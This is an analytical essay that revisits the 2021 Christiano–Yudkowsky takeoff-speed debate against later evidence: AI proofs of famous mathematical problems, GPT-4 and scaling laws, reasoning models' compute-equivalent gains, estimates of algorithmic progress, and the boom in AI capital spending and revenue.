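Even so, 0.96 bits is the most Yudkowsky can lead by, because the two men were forecasting different events. Christiano's was a proof before the growth, and Yudkowsky's was a proof before the end of the world. Any proof that meets Christiano's condition also meets Yudkowsky's, so Christiano must have given Yudkowsky's event at least one in three, and Yudkowsky must have given Christiano's event at most his stated figure. Comparing them on the same event can therefore only shrink Yudkowsky's lead. If Christiano would have given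 50% to a proof before the end, Yudkowsky's lead falls to 0.38 bits using his 65% figure, and Christiano leads by 0.32 bits using Yudkowsky's 40% figure. The 50% is invented, but Christiano did say later that month that there would be plenty of time for the proof before the growth.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also never agreed to keep score on this question, and neither forecast had a date. A proof in 2045 would have earned the same credit as one in 2026, so neither could earn extra credit for expecting it early. Christiano had guessed that Yudkowsky's probability was above 90%. If Yudkowsky had accepted that figure instead of being more cautious, he would now be up to 1.43 bits ahead.

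Yudkowsky reacted much more strongly than his 2021 numbers suggest he should have. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In 2021, however, his figures implied that if the world ended soon, there was a 60% chance it would end without a machine proof.

Yudkowsky later strengthened the claim. In a post written well before the proof, he named the Riemann hypothesis as a danger threshold (Snider 2026, *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*). Snider agrees that the proof makes short timelines more likely but disagrees that it makes doom more likely, because AI became superhuman at research before it could act with much independence in the real world.

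### From contests to open problems

On 14 September 2021 Christiano wrote that AI would probably move "slowly through the human range on many tasks", while Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that it would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Christiano gave no number of years, and he wasn't sure they could turn the disagreement into a bet.

AI improved quickly at mathematics. When Christiano set the terms of the Olympiad bet in February 2022, the best theorem prover had solved two old Olympiad problems. Two and a half years later, AI was at the level of a very good contestant. It then began to produce research results, small ones at first. In spring 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 research problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23 of them and matched it on another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution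 in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have got any single one of these results in a few months.

In 2026 the famous problems began to fall:

- On 19 July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.
- In September an OpenAI model showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had fallen before.
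- On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems.
- On 20 November came the Riemann hypothesis.

AI went from a near-miss at the 2024 Olympiad to the Jacobian conjecture in almost exactly two years. Go programs had gained about one amateur rank a year and stayed below professional level for more than three decades. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected later systems to cross the human range faster than Go programs did, and in mathematics he was right.

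AI does seem to have been past the top of the human range by then. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to its model, which made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier. The model failed on about nine in ten problems, but specialists had also failed to solve them, and no person has ever solved hundreds of such problems at once.

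Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, so most don't fit the common explanation that AI succeeds by searching for counterexamples, where one lucky find settles the question. The Jacobian result does fit it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter among human results over the past decade.

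Christiano's claim was about many tasks, so rapid progress in one doesn't refute it. Mathematics may also allow unusually fast progress, because a computer can check a proof and a model can practise against the checker without waiting for a person. Yudkowsky made a similar point after the Riemann proof, writing that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test". Fast progress in mathematics therefore doesn't imply the same pace in teaching or management, where nobody can check an answer in seconds.

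### A jump or a steep climb?

Measured by solved problems, mathematical progress jumped in 2026. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

Long before AI, mathematicians who couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros lie on the critical line, tried to prove that some fraction of them do. Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that at least a third do, and by 2026 the figure had risen to 41.6%. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the figure to 67.2%. At the earlier rate of about eight points in 52 years, that gain of 25.6 points would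 have taken roughly 160 years.

Both numbers can exaggerate how suddenly AI improved. If the difficulty of OpenAI's 4,000 problems follows a bell curve and AI's ability rises by one standard deviation a year, then AI that can solve 372 of them this year could solve about 40 last year and two the year before, and will be able to solve about 1,500 next year. Steady improvement therefore looks sudden when AI reaches the difficulty level of most of the problems. But as Yudkowsky complained about Go, someone defending gradual progress can nearly always find a scale on which a jump looks smooth.

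A fairer measure is the one Christiano proposed in 2021, the computing power that a fixed task needs as methods improve. That requirement may be falling. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is too little to have run the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. But the October problems were different from the earlier ones, so these figures can't yet be used to extrapolate a trend.

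Christiano also made an exception for fields in which few people work, and in 2022 he described theorem-proving as one of them. Few people work on the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line, so the exception covers that problem. It doesn't cover the general-purpose AI models that solved these problems, because they came out of an industry with enormous investment.

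The competition between the companies fits Christiano's view better, because no lone project with a secret was far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie but doesn't force them onto the critical line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had worked through that proof. Anthropic had a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis a month later, and Alpöge credits an argument from OpenAI that he recognized as related to his own, with one ingredient missing. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on the day he announced the proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also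 announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result than OpenAI's.

A slightly worse AI did come before the one that succeeded, as Christiano had predicted in his essay. But it came about three months earlier, not years, and hardly anyone saw it as a sign that the full proof was close. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to the October release, including Tim Santens's remark that he had thought the quasi-Riemann result "complete science fiction". Häggström writes that the full proof still came as a huge surprise, even after that release and Claude's partial result in August. Yudkowsky noted that a week beforehand, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

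## Did language models stay on trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the reasoning models?

GPT-4 stayed roughly on trend, but the reasoning models rose above it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did about as well as people who trusted the trends of 2021 expected. From September 2024, OpenAI and then its rivals trained models to work through long chains of thought before answering. This improved results on maths and science tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have, and AI has since improved roughly twice as fast on the broadest measures of ability. These systems test Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement more directly than the Olympiad did, because both men discussed this line of systems in 2021 and a large number of companies compete to build it.

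### What each man expected

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. By 2021 researchers knew that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers increase computing power, data and model size.

On 21 September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how to forecast scores on a maths benchmark. Christiano said he would look at how fast scores had risen with model size, guess how much bigger people would make the models, and assume the trend held. He agreed that any big break in the relation between size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, and said the same of a change of method that improved loss as much as a tenfold increase in model size on a task that looked valuable. He allowed for a few such changes, perhaps one for any given important task.

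Christiano took a stricter position three days later, when he and colleagues returned to the subject. He repeated that a clever idea worth more than four times the compute would surprise him, and that he expected no more wins as big as the transformer. He guessed that the largest such gain was already below tenfold in machine translation and would be below twofold for tasks that transform the world. He defined an innovation as an advance that takes little work to find compared with the work people have already put into the problem.

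He also expected small improvements to accumulate at a modest rate, with the compute needed for a fixed task usually falling by less than half each year.

Yudkowsky gave fewer numbers. On 22 September he said that the trend for any one technology, held fixed, often breaks down, and that benchmark scores often stay on trend but stop reflecting real ability. He also said that trends across several technologies sometimes break upwards when somebody invents something as important as the transformer. Two days later he said he didn't expect anyone to reach AGI by "Stack More Layers", his name for making the same kind of network bigger. He thought it would take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four.

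Cotra summed up Yudkowsky as predicting that people would not find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3. About an hour earlier, he had made a weaker claim. In the published log of his exchange with Shulman, he said it wouldn't shock him if GPT-4 kept to the trend on benchmarks but did "not seem very much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation". He gave no probability, and he thought a break of this kind was more likely to come somewhere before GPT-6 than as early as GPT-4. Shulman disagreed because people's impressions of how much sense a model made had so far tracked its benchmark scores, and he expected that to continue. Scaling laws had held while compute grew by eight or nine orders of magnitude, so he was fairly confident about the next two, though not about the next ten.

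### GPT-4

Yudkowsky had estimated what Christiano's view seemed to imply for GPT-3's successor. GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train and had begun to earn money, so somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on the next model. After allowing for better methods and a correction from Shulman to one of his figures, Yudkowsky settled on about 30 times GPT-3's effective compute by May 2022. GPT-4 came out ten months after that date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more than $100 million, which was close to Yudkowsky's figure.

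OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a direct test of scaling laws. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its loss by extending a curve fitted to the losses of small models, each trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems nearly as accurately, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. This strongly supports trusting the trend, though OpenAI chose which predictions to publish and kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

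People also noticed the difference in conversation. According to the same document, human judges preferred GPT-4's answer to that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on about 70% of prompts, and GPT-3.5 was already far easier to talk to than GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation and that the difference showed on harder tasks. But few users would have called the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 small, so Shulman was right, and the outcome that Yudkowsky had thought possible did not happen. Scaling was not the only cause of the improvement. OpenAI had also trained the later models on people's ratings of their answers, which made them much better at conversation in a way that the loss curves don't capture.

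Before GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence in favor of people who trusted scaling, but thought they would lose more credit than they had gained if GPT-4 failed to scale impressively. It did scale impressively, so by that standard they gained a little more credit. The gain was small because a strong trend usually continues for one more step.

GPT-4's lead over other companies' models fits Christiano's view less well. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. No other company matched that until 352 days later, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored 127. That is a long lead in a crowded field, but OpenAI probably gained much of it by spending more than its rivals on one model, and Christiano never said that rivals who spend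 less should keep up. The score is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 122.

### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

The loss curves fell smoothly, but some abilities seemed to arrive all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was arithmetic with small numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost none of it right, and the score rose suddenly at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). If loss is smooth but abilities are not, you can use a scaling law to predict how well the next model will predict text but not much about what it will be able to do, which would support Yudkowsky's side of the debate.

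Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its scores rose gradually instead of suddenly.

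The effect is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily. In the second, almost nothing happens for a long time and then the ability appears.

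Christiano had described the same effect on 21 September 2021. He said that hard problems "will be flat for a while and then go up later", so forecasters should measure a spectrum of difficulties. He also thought that the sudden gains people had reported in GPT-3 were basically artefacts of measurement. Epoch AI's indices now follow his advice about difficulty. Its maths index assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and ability rises steadily from three points below the difficulty to three above it, the chance of a right answer rises from 5% to 95%.

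But some of the suddenness seems to be real. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on several tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a particular value, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Most researchers would now probably agree that the scoring produced most of the dramatic curves, that a few thresholds remain, and that nobody can reliably predict which ability will appear at which loss.

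Partial credit also matters more to a forecaster than to a user. Someone who wants a working program has no use for one that is 90% right, so for that person the ability does arrive suddenly. This is a version of Yudkowsky's point about nuclear piles. Christiano's reply still applies, because anyone who tracks the partial scores can see the threshold approaching.

### The fourfold test

Reasoning models were the hardest test of Christiano's forecast about clever ideas. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. To make them, OpenAI took an ordinary language model, probably GPT-4o, and rewarded it for chains of thought that led to right answers. This extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute already used to train the model. The reasoning models also take much longer to answer each question than ordinary models do.

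The measure for such a change is the compute-equivalent gain, an idea Christiano and Yudkowsky were working towards in 2021. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimated this gain for o1 much as Christiano had suggested. It plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then used the curve to estimate how much training compute a model of the old kind would have needed to match o1's score, and divided that by the amount GPT-4o had used.

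On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about 9. Estimates for other benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, centered on about 10. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar figure, assuming 3.7 is 3.5 plus reasoning training.

Christiano's central estimate was wrong. Ten is well above four, and the reasoning models came three years after his forecast, which is a fair reading of his "few years". Two details make the miss smaller.

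About half of the gain comes from thinking longer when answering and about half from the training itself. The two effects multiply, so each is worth about √10, or 3.2, times the compute. Christiano had specified training compute, and if only the training half counts, the gain falls just short of his threshold. The other half adds to the cost of every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text per answer with extended thinking on as with it off. But counting only the training half is too kind to Christiano, because the training also made the longer thinking useful. GPT-4o could not have turned all that extra time into better answers.

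Christiano had named two limits, one on 21 September and one on 24 September. Reasoning exceeded the later limit but fits the earlier one, which allowed a single tenfold innovation per important task. He also said on the 21st that the question that felt most fundamental was whether changes would be equivalent to 10 to 100 times more compute, or would produce models that were radically better or scaled much better. A tenfold gain is at the low end of what he had called ordinary.

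Epoch AI thought reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. The gain from reasoning was about tenfold, which matches the smaller of the two gains Christiano had found in the original transformer paper. The larger was a hundredfold.

Later experiments suggest that Christiano undervalued the transformer. On 21 September he guessed that the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, would be only about three times less efficient at modelling language if people kept tuning it. Yudkowsky suspected that the older designs would level off or fail at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a study in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at a small amount of training compute and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that amount, so the gap widened with scale, as Yudkowsky expected. Extending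 the curves to a training run about 100,000 times larger than any in the study gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though no experiment has tested them that far. Because the transformer was a much bigger improvement than Christiano thought, his prediction that there would be no more wins as big may well be right on this evidence.

Large compute-equivalent gains don't correspond to training runs that anyone could actually do. Yudkowsky thinks techniques saturate, so that beyond some point no amount of compute makes up for a missing idea. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar limit, since there is not enough text in the world to train a model of the old kind that is many orders of magnitude larger than today's. OpenAI did try a smaller scale-up with GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, which it released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on Epoch's index, against 129 for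 the latest GPT-4o and 143 for o1. Scaling still worked. It produced more than half the gain that reasoning did, at much greater expense.

Ability did jump, though on Epoch's index the jump was modest by the standards of past technology. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was about 7.5 points ahead of the best model without reasoning, or a little over a year of progress at the rate those models were improving. By comparison, Christiano thought AlphaZero had put computer Go about ten years ahead.

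### A steeper line

The trend line also became steeper, whereas a single tenfold gain should only have raised it once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

Extending the old trend of 6 points a year from GPT-4.5 gives a score of about 145 for June 2026. The best model that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162, which is 17 points higher, or nearly three years of progress at the old rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored about 145 in March 2025, more than a year before the old trend would have reached that score.

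Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this more carefully on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and scored them on how well they predicted what came next. Three of the measures were the general index, an index built from maths problems, and the time horizons for software tasks estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. On all three, the best forecast came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

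The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no outside tools. A break in the trend would be hard to see because there are only about twelve months of results from before reasoning models, but the more likely reason is that companies have not trained their models for this sort of task. The other three measures consist mostly of maths and programming, where a computer can check an answer and a company can reward a model automatically. Epoch AI's 2025 study of reasoning found the same pattern. Reasoning helped on about 90% of the benchmarks in the study but did little for creative writing or for guessing where a photograph was taken.

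There are also doubts about the measurements. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to an IQ scale, on which the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line or a bend on such a scale partly reflects how its makers built it. Benchmark designers also write new tests with the current models in mind. The index and METR's time horizons could show the same bend because they share these flaws.

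The dates of the speedup don't line up perfectly with the release of reasoning models either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from late 2025, dates the speedup to April 2024 in Epoch's own index and to October 2024 in the time horizons. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to about February or March 2024 and points out that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trend. OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September 2024. Companies can have internal models that are ahead of their products, and a speedup is hard to date from a handful of releases, but reasoning training may still be only part of the cause. Over the same months, companies also used more reinforcement learning in general and let models use more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI says it can't cleanly separate these changes.

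I would not put much weight on the index's exact slope, but a 17-point gap is hard to explain by the choice of scale.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the comparison back to December 2021 and finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The figures from before 2023 are rough.

The change of slope counts for Yudkowsky, who had expected trends that span several technologies to break upwards now and then. Christiano would have followed the trend and predicted too little progress. The reason the trend kept rising is also a problem for his view. He had argued that the easy gains in crowded fields are gone, and language models were as crowded as any field in AI. But a new method brings new easy gains. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that reasoning was so new that plenty of easy gains probably remained, and it expected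 high returns for at least another year. Crowding then sped up progress, because a rich industry made the new gains very quickly.

The line may have steepened again in 2026. According to Globaia, an assessment METR published on 5 November estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The assessment used Anthropic's version of the index and included models the company had not released.

### One laboratory or several?

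Yudkowsky's worry was about a single project that finds a secret and leaves everyone else behind. OpenAI did have the new method first, but it didn't have it to itself for long. The scores here come from Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Company | Released | Days after o1-preview | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sept 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
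| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google DeepMind | 21 Jan 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.6 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed o1-preview in a little over four months and seems to have used less training compute than OpenAI. Google DeepMind passed the full o1 three and a half months after its release. Rivals had needed almost a year to pass GPT-4.

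Christiano's picture fits this well. On 24 September 2021 he had said that what mattered for the end of the story was how much progress came from unpredictable innovations by small groups, and how much from scaling up and ordinary incremental work. Reasoning was an innovation, but a large company developed it, the ingredients were public, and several others had working versions within months. Still, a lead of four or five months is longer than some of the gaps that worried Yudkowsky, and it would be decisive if an AI could foom in a few weeks.

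### How fast does training get cheaper?

Christiano's forecast about steady improvement has fared worse than his forecast about big ideas. He expected the compute needed for a fixed task to fall by less than half each year. After the logs came out, he rounded this to efficiency doubling roughly every year. Yudkowsky had suggested in passing that waiting about three months was worth as much as doubling the hardware, which implies that the compute needed falls sixteenfold every year. He meant this mainly for the period close to AGI, though he expected signs of it earlier.

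One way to estimate the real rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least compute in each period, and fit a trend to those compute figures. The other is to fit a statistical model of compute, ability and time to many systems at once. Both methods lack data because companies seldom publish how much compute they use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates. An earlier one from Epoch AI has the compute requirement halving every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold.

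Epoch AI's more recent survey gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from training done after a model has learned to predict text. The highest serious estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the least compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls.

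| Source | Fall in compute for a fixed result, per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | less than 2× | more than 12 months |
| Experiments on network design that Epoch AI describes | 2.2× | 10 months |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 7½ months |
| Amodei | 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's current best guess | 10× | 3½ months |
| Yudkowsky's remark, 2021 | 16× | 3 months |
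| MIRI | 60× | 2 months |

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones. Between September 2021 and December 2026, a twofold yearly fall cuts the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of 37, a threefold fall by about 300, and a tenfold fall by about 160,000.

The high figures need discounting. A reader of the LessWrong version of MIRI's analysis called its figure an overestimate, because companies tune later models harder to the benchmarks, more test questions leak into the training data over time, and later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author agreed that the first two were important limitations but replied that a better training method is real progress, though the comparison may be unfair if reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. Models trained with little compute also learn from models trained with much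 more. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, a small model kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Even the lower figures depend on assumptions. One critic argued that a statistical study by an Epoch AI researcher could overstate the yearly rate as much as ninefold.

Christiano's rate still looks too slow. He may have been right, since published estimates go as low as 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI's interval implies only about a 10% chance of that. He was closer on where the gains would come from. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, from 2019, although their designs are not very different. It suspects that most of the improvement came from better data, on which companies now spend billions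 of dollars a year. Christiano expected progress to come from this kind of ordinary, incremental work by many people, but several times more slowly.

The gains from network design fit Christiano's view less well. In the study of LSTMs and transformers, most of the gain came from the transformer and from DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so a small test would have underestimated them.

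### Did anyone see it coming?

People who followed the trend predicted GPT-4's loss before the model existed. Nobody in the 2021 debate predicted the reasoning models with a date and a size, though Christiano and Yudkowsky both came surprisingly close to describing them.

On 21 September 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano to name some possible changes to GPT-3, so that he could call each one large or small. One item on Christiano's list was "Internal stochastic actions trained with reinforce". Stochastic actions are choices the network makes partly at random, and REINFORCE is a basic method of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky said this change sounded large, though he wasn't sure he was imagining it correctly. Reasoning models do something very similar. They write out a chain of thought, choosing each word partly at random, and reinforcement learning strengthens the choices that lead to good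 answers.

A moment earlier, Christiano had said he expected that stacking more layers, perhaps with a change to the loss (the target that training aims at), would be enough for GPT-3 to seem to understand what was going on. Reasoning training changes that target. Yudkowsky predicted that the model able to convince people it was smart, perhaps GPT-6 or a relative, would have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3. The large models of 2025 were still transformers, so Christiano was closer on the architecture, but Yudkowsky was closer on his broader point that some change would let the model do a different kind of thing.

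Shulman came closest to naming where a break from the trend would appear. On 21 September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university maths contest, would show that Yudkowsky's view was right. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with much more impact than the transformer, not from higher spending. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much likelier on his view, but said he wasn't predicting it for the next three years. OpenAI released o1-preview nine days before that period ended, and its biggest gains were in maths and programming. The discovery behind it did not have much more impact than the transformer and did not stay local, so Shulman's condition was only partly met.

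## Did investment and revenue grow before the arrival of world-changing AI?

Yes, both grew on roughly the scale Christiano described. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no revenue in 2021, but by mid-2026 their combined revenue was more than $50 billion a year. Christiano foresaw this boom much better than Yudkowsky did, but he got some major details wrong. Revenue has grown several times faster than he guessed. He also expected Nvidia to lose its lead in AI chips, but it has pulled further ahead. World output, which he used to define takeoff speed, is still growing at its usual rate of a little over 3% a year.

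### The boom Christiano described

On 14 September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that by things getting crazy in AI, he meant that Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chip manufacturing would expand fast enough to drive up the prices of its inputs. Investors would bid up AI companies, and the money would pay for research, hardware and new data centers worth a significant fraction of world output. He estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting on something more like trillions.

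Yudkowsky asked whether people would spend this money in the hope of future profit or because profits were already in the trillions. Christiano said it would be largely hope, but that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment in AI could grow rapidly only if there were a way to make huge profits from it that regulators could not block, as there had been with Bitcoin. Soaring valuations would not impress him much, because Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel.

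A week later, Yudkowsky softened his position, saying that a gigantic AGI project would not shock him, although he would be somewhat surprised if it cost more than a chip factory. He thought that spending more than $50 billion on one AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano's view. He guessed that passing $10 trillion was about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own, which would make it 4.3 bits of evidence (log₂ 20).

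### Spending rose steeply and steadily

Capital spending is what a company pays for things that last, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The totals here are for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta:

| Year | Capital spending | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (the companies' forecasts) | about 78% |
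| 2027 | possibly over $1 trillion (Wall Street forecasts) | about 37% or more |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) is the source of the 2026 forecasts. It reports that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, and the table's first figure is calculated from that comparison. The 2025 total comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), and the 2027 forecast from The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Totals differ with the accounting. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

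Christiano said in 2021 that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if an industry that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history suddenly spent $1 trillion in a single year. Nothing like that has happened. Spending has less than doubled each year, and the companies announced most of the growth in advance.

The amount companies are spending matches Christiano's forecast better than what they are spending it on. Google alone expects to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, but its data centers also run its search engine and serve paying customers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Google's cloud revenue had grown 63% in a year, to $20 billion a quarter, and that customers had signed up for another $462 billion of cloud services. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates that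 only part of the big companies' capital spending is for AI, perhaps $600 billion. Spending on research is much smaller than that, and has not reached the trillions Christiano forecast.

He also guessed, on 21 September 2021, that making and developing hardware and software would account for 10–20% of the economy when AI takes over the work of improving AI. The four companies' spending is about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

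### Spending in the hope of profit

Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky's question about hope and profit was half right. Spending is far ahead of revenue. Wiblin estimates that the data centers companies are building in 2026 must bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, because the chips have a limited life. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That is far short of trillions, but within the range Christiano called easy in 2021, when he said AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue if companies just redirected money they already spent on technology research.

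*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five biggest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in. The Daily Upside reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced the largest quarterly profit in its history, but its shares fell more than 7% because it had also raised its spending forecast by $15 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned that spending plans could threaten the credit quality of six companies, including the four in the table. Christiano had expected a limit of this sort, because he thought accounting problems and a shortage of "smart money" would keep spending from going even higher.

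Valuations rose as Christiano had described. Nvidia passed $5 trillion in October 2025, several times what Tesla or all Bitcoin had been worth in September 2021. A share sale that month valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and a funding round in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion. On 21 September 2021, Christiano had asked whether Yudkowsky's view implied that AI companies would not reach valuations in the tens of trillions before the end. Yudkowsky did not answer directly. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were together worth about $16 trillion at the end of 2025, although all but Nvidia make most of their money from businesses older than the boom.

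### Scarce chips and dear memory

AI chips also became more expensive to rent. The cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade, according to Wiblin. But the rent for an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, and ended slightly higher than it had been two years earlier. Much better chips had come out since the H100, and the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year, but demand was growing faster.

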